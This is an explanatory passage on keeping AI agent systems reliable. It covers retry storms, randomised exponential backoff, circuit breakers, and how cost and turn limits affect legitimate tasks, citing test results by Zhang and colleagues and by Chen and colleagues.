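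When a service slows down, its clients may repeat their requests and make the overload worse. This is called a retry storm, and it grows quickly if several layers of software retry independently. Suppose the orchestrator's model tries a payment three times, the client sends each attempt up to three times, and the gateway forwards each of those requests up to three times. The payments server could then receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one payment.

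Only one layer should retry, and it should be ordinary software. A model that receives the error may simply call the tool again at once, whereas the client can wait longer after each failure. Before retry *n*, counting from zero, it waits a random time between zero and

min(*M*, *w* × 2ⁿ).

With *w* = 1 second and *M* = 60 seconds, the longest possible waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 60 seconds. Randomising the waits keeps hundreds of agents that fail at the same moment from all retrying together. If the server specifies when it will accept calls again, the client should wait at least until then. The client should not retry after errors that waiting cannot fix, such as a missing account number.

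If the service stays down, even patient retries are wasted. A circuit breaker, which can run in the client or the gateway, stops the calls for a while:

1. It normally lets calls through and counts failures.
2. After five failures in a row, for example, it refuses new calls immediately for 30 seconds.
3. It then lets one test call through. If that succeeds, normal service resumes, and if it fails, the wait starts again.

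The refusal should include notice that the service is unavailable and when to try again, so that the agent can pause the task or work on something else. The breaker should count only signs of a failing service, such as timeouts. If it also counted invalid requests, a single broken or malicious agent could send five and cut off everyone else. The test call should be a harmless request, such as a status check, and not a payment that may already have gone through.

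### When a limit stops legitimate work

A budget protects the company's money, but an attacker can try to stop the work by exhausting it. Limits also interrupt legitimate tasks that take longer than expected. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a limit of five tool turns in a row stopped all 60 legitimate tasks of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. When the researchers applied this limit only if the context was also growing abnormally, it stopped none of the 60 tasks, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, the cost limit of $0.10 interrupted seven of the legitimate tasks.

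Zhang and colleagues then tried raising the limit as a task progressed, from $0.10 to $0.13 and then $0.16. The host raised it only after verifying that the agent had reached certain milestones, and did not rely on the agent's own report of progress. With this schedule, agents completed 22 of 24 tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10. All nine tasks that the fixed limit interrupted had already passed nine of their ten milestones, so a slightly low limit can be wasteful. The comparison does not show that checking progress helped, because the flexible schedule also allowed agents to spend more.

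A limit that suits one kind of work may be useless for another. In tests by Chen and colleagues, customer-service tasks used about 180,000 model tokens on average without any attack. A company should measure its own ordinary tasks and set each limit somewhat above the longest of them, provided it can afford to lose that amount in an attack. When a task reaches the limit, the host can save the task's verified progress and ask an employee whether to continue. For a batch of invoices, the employee would need to see which payments have gone through, how much the agent has spent and what remains.
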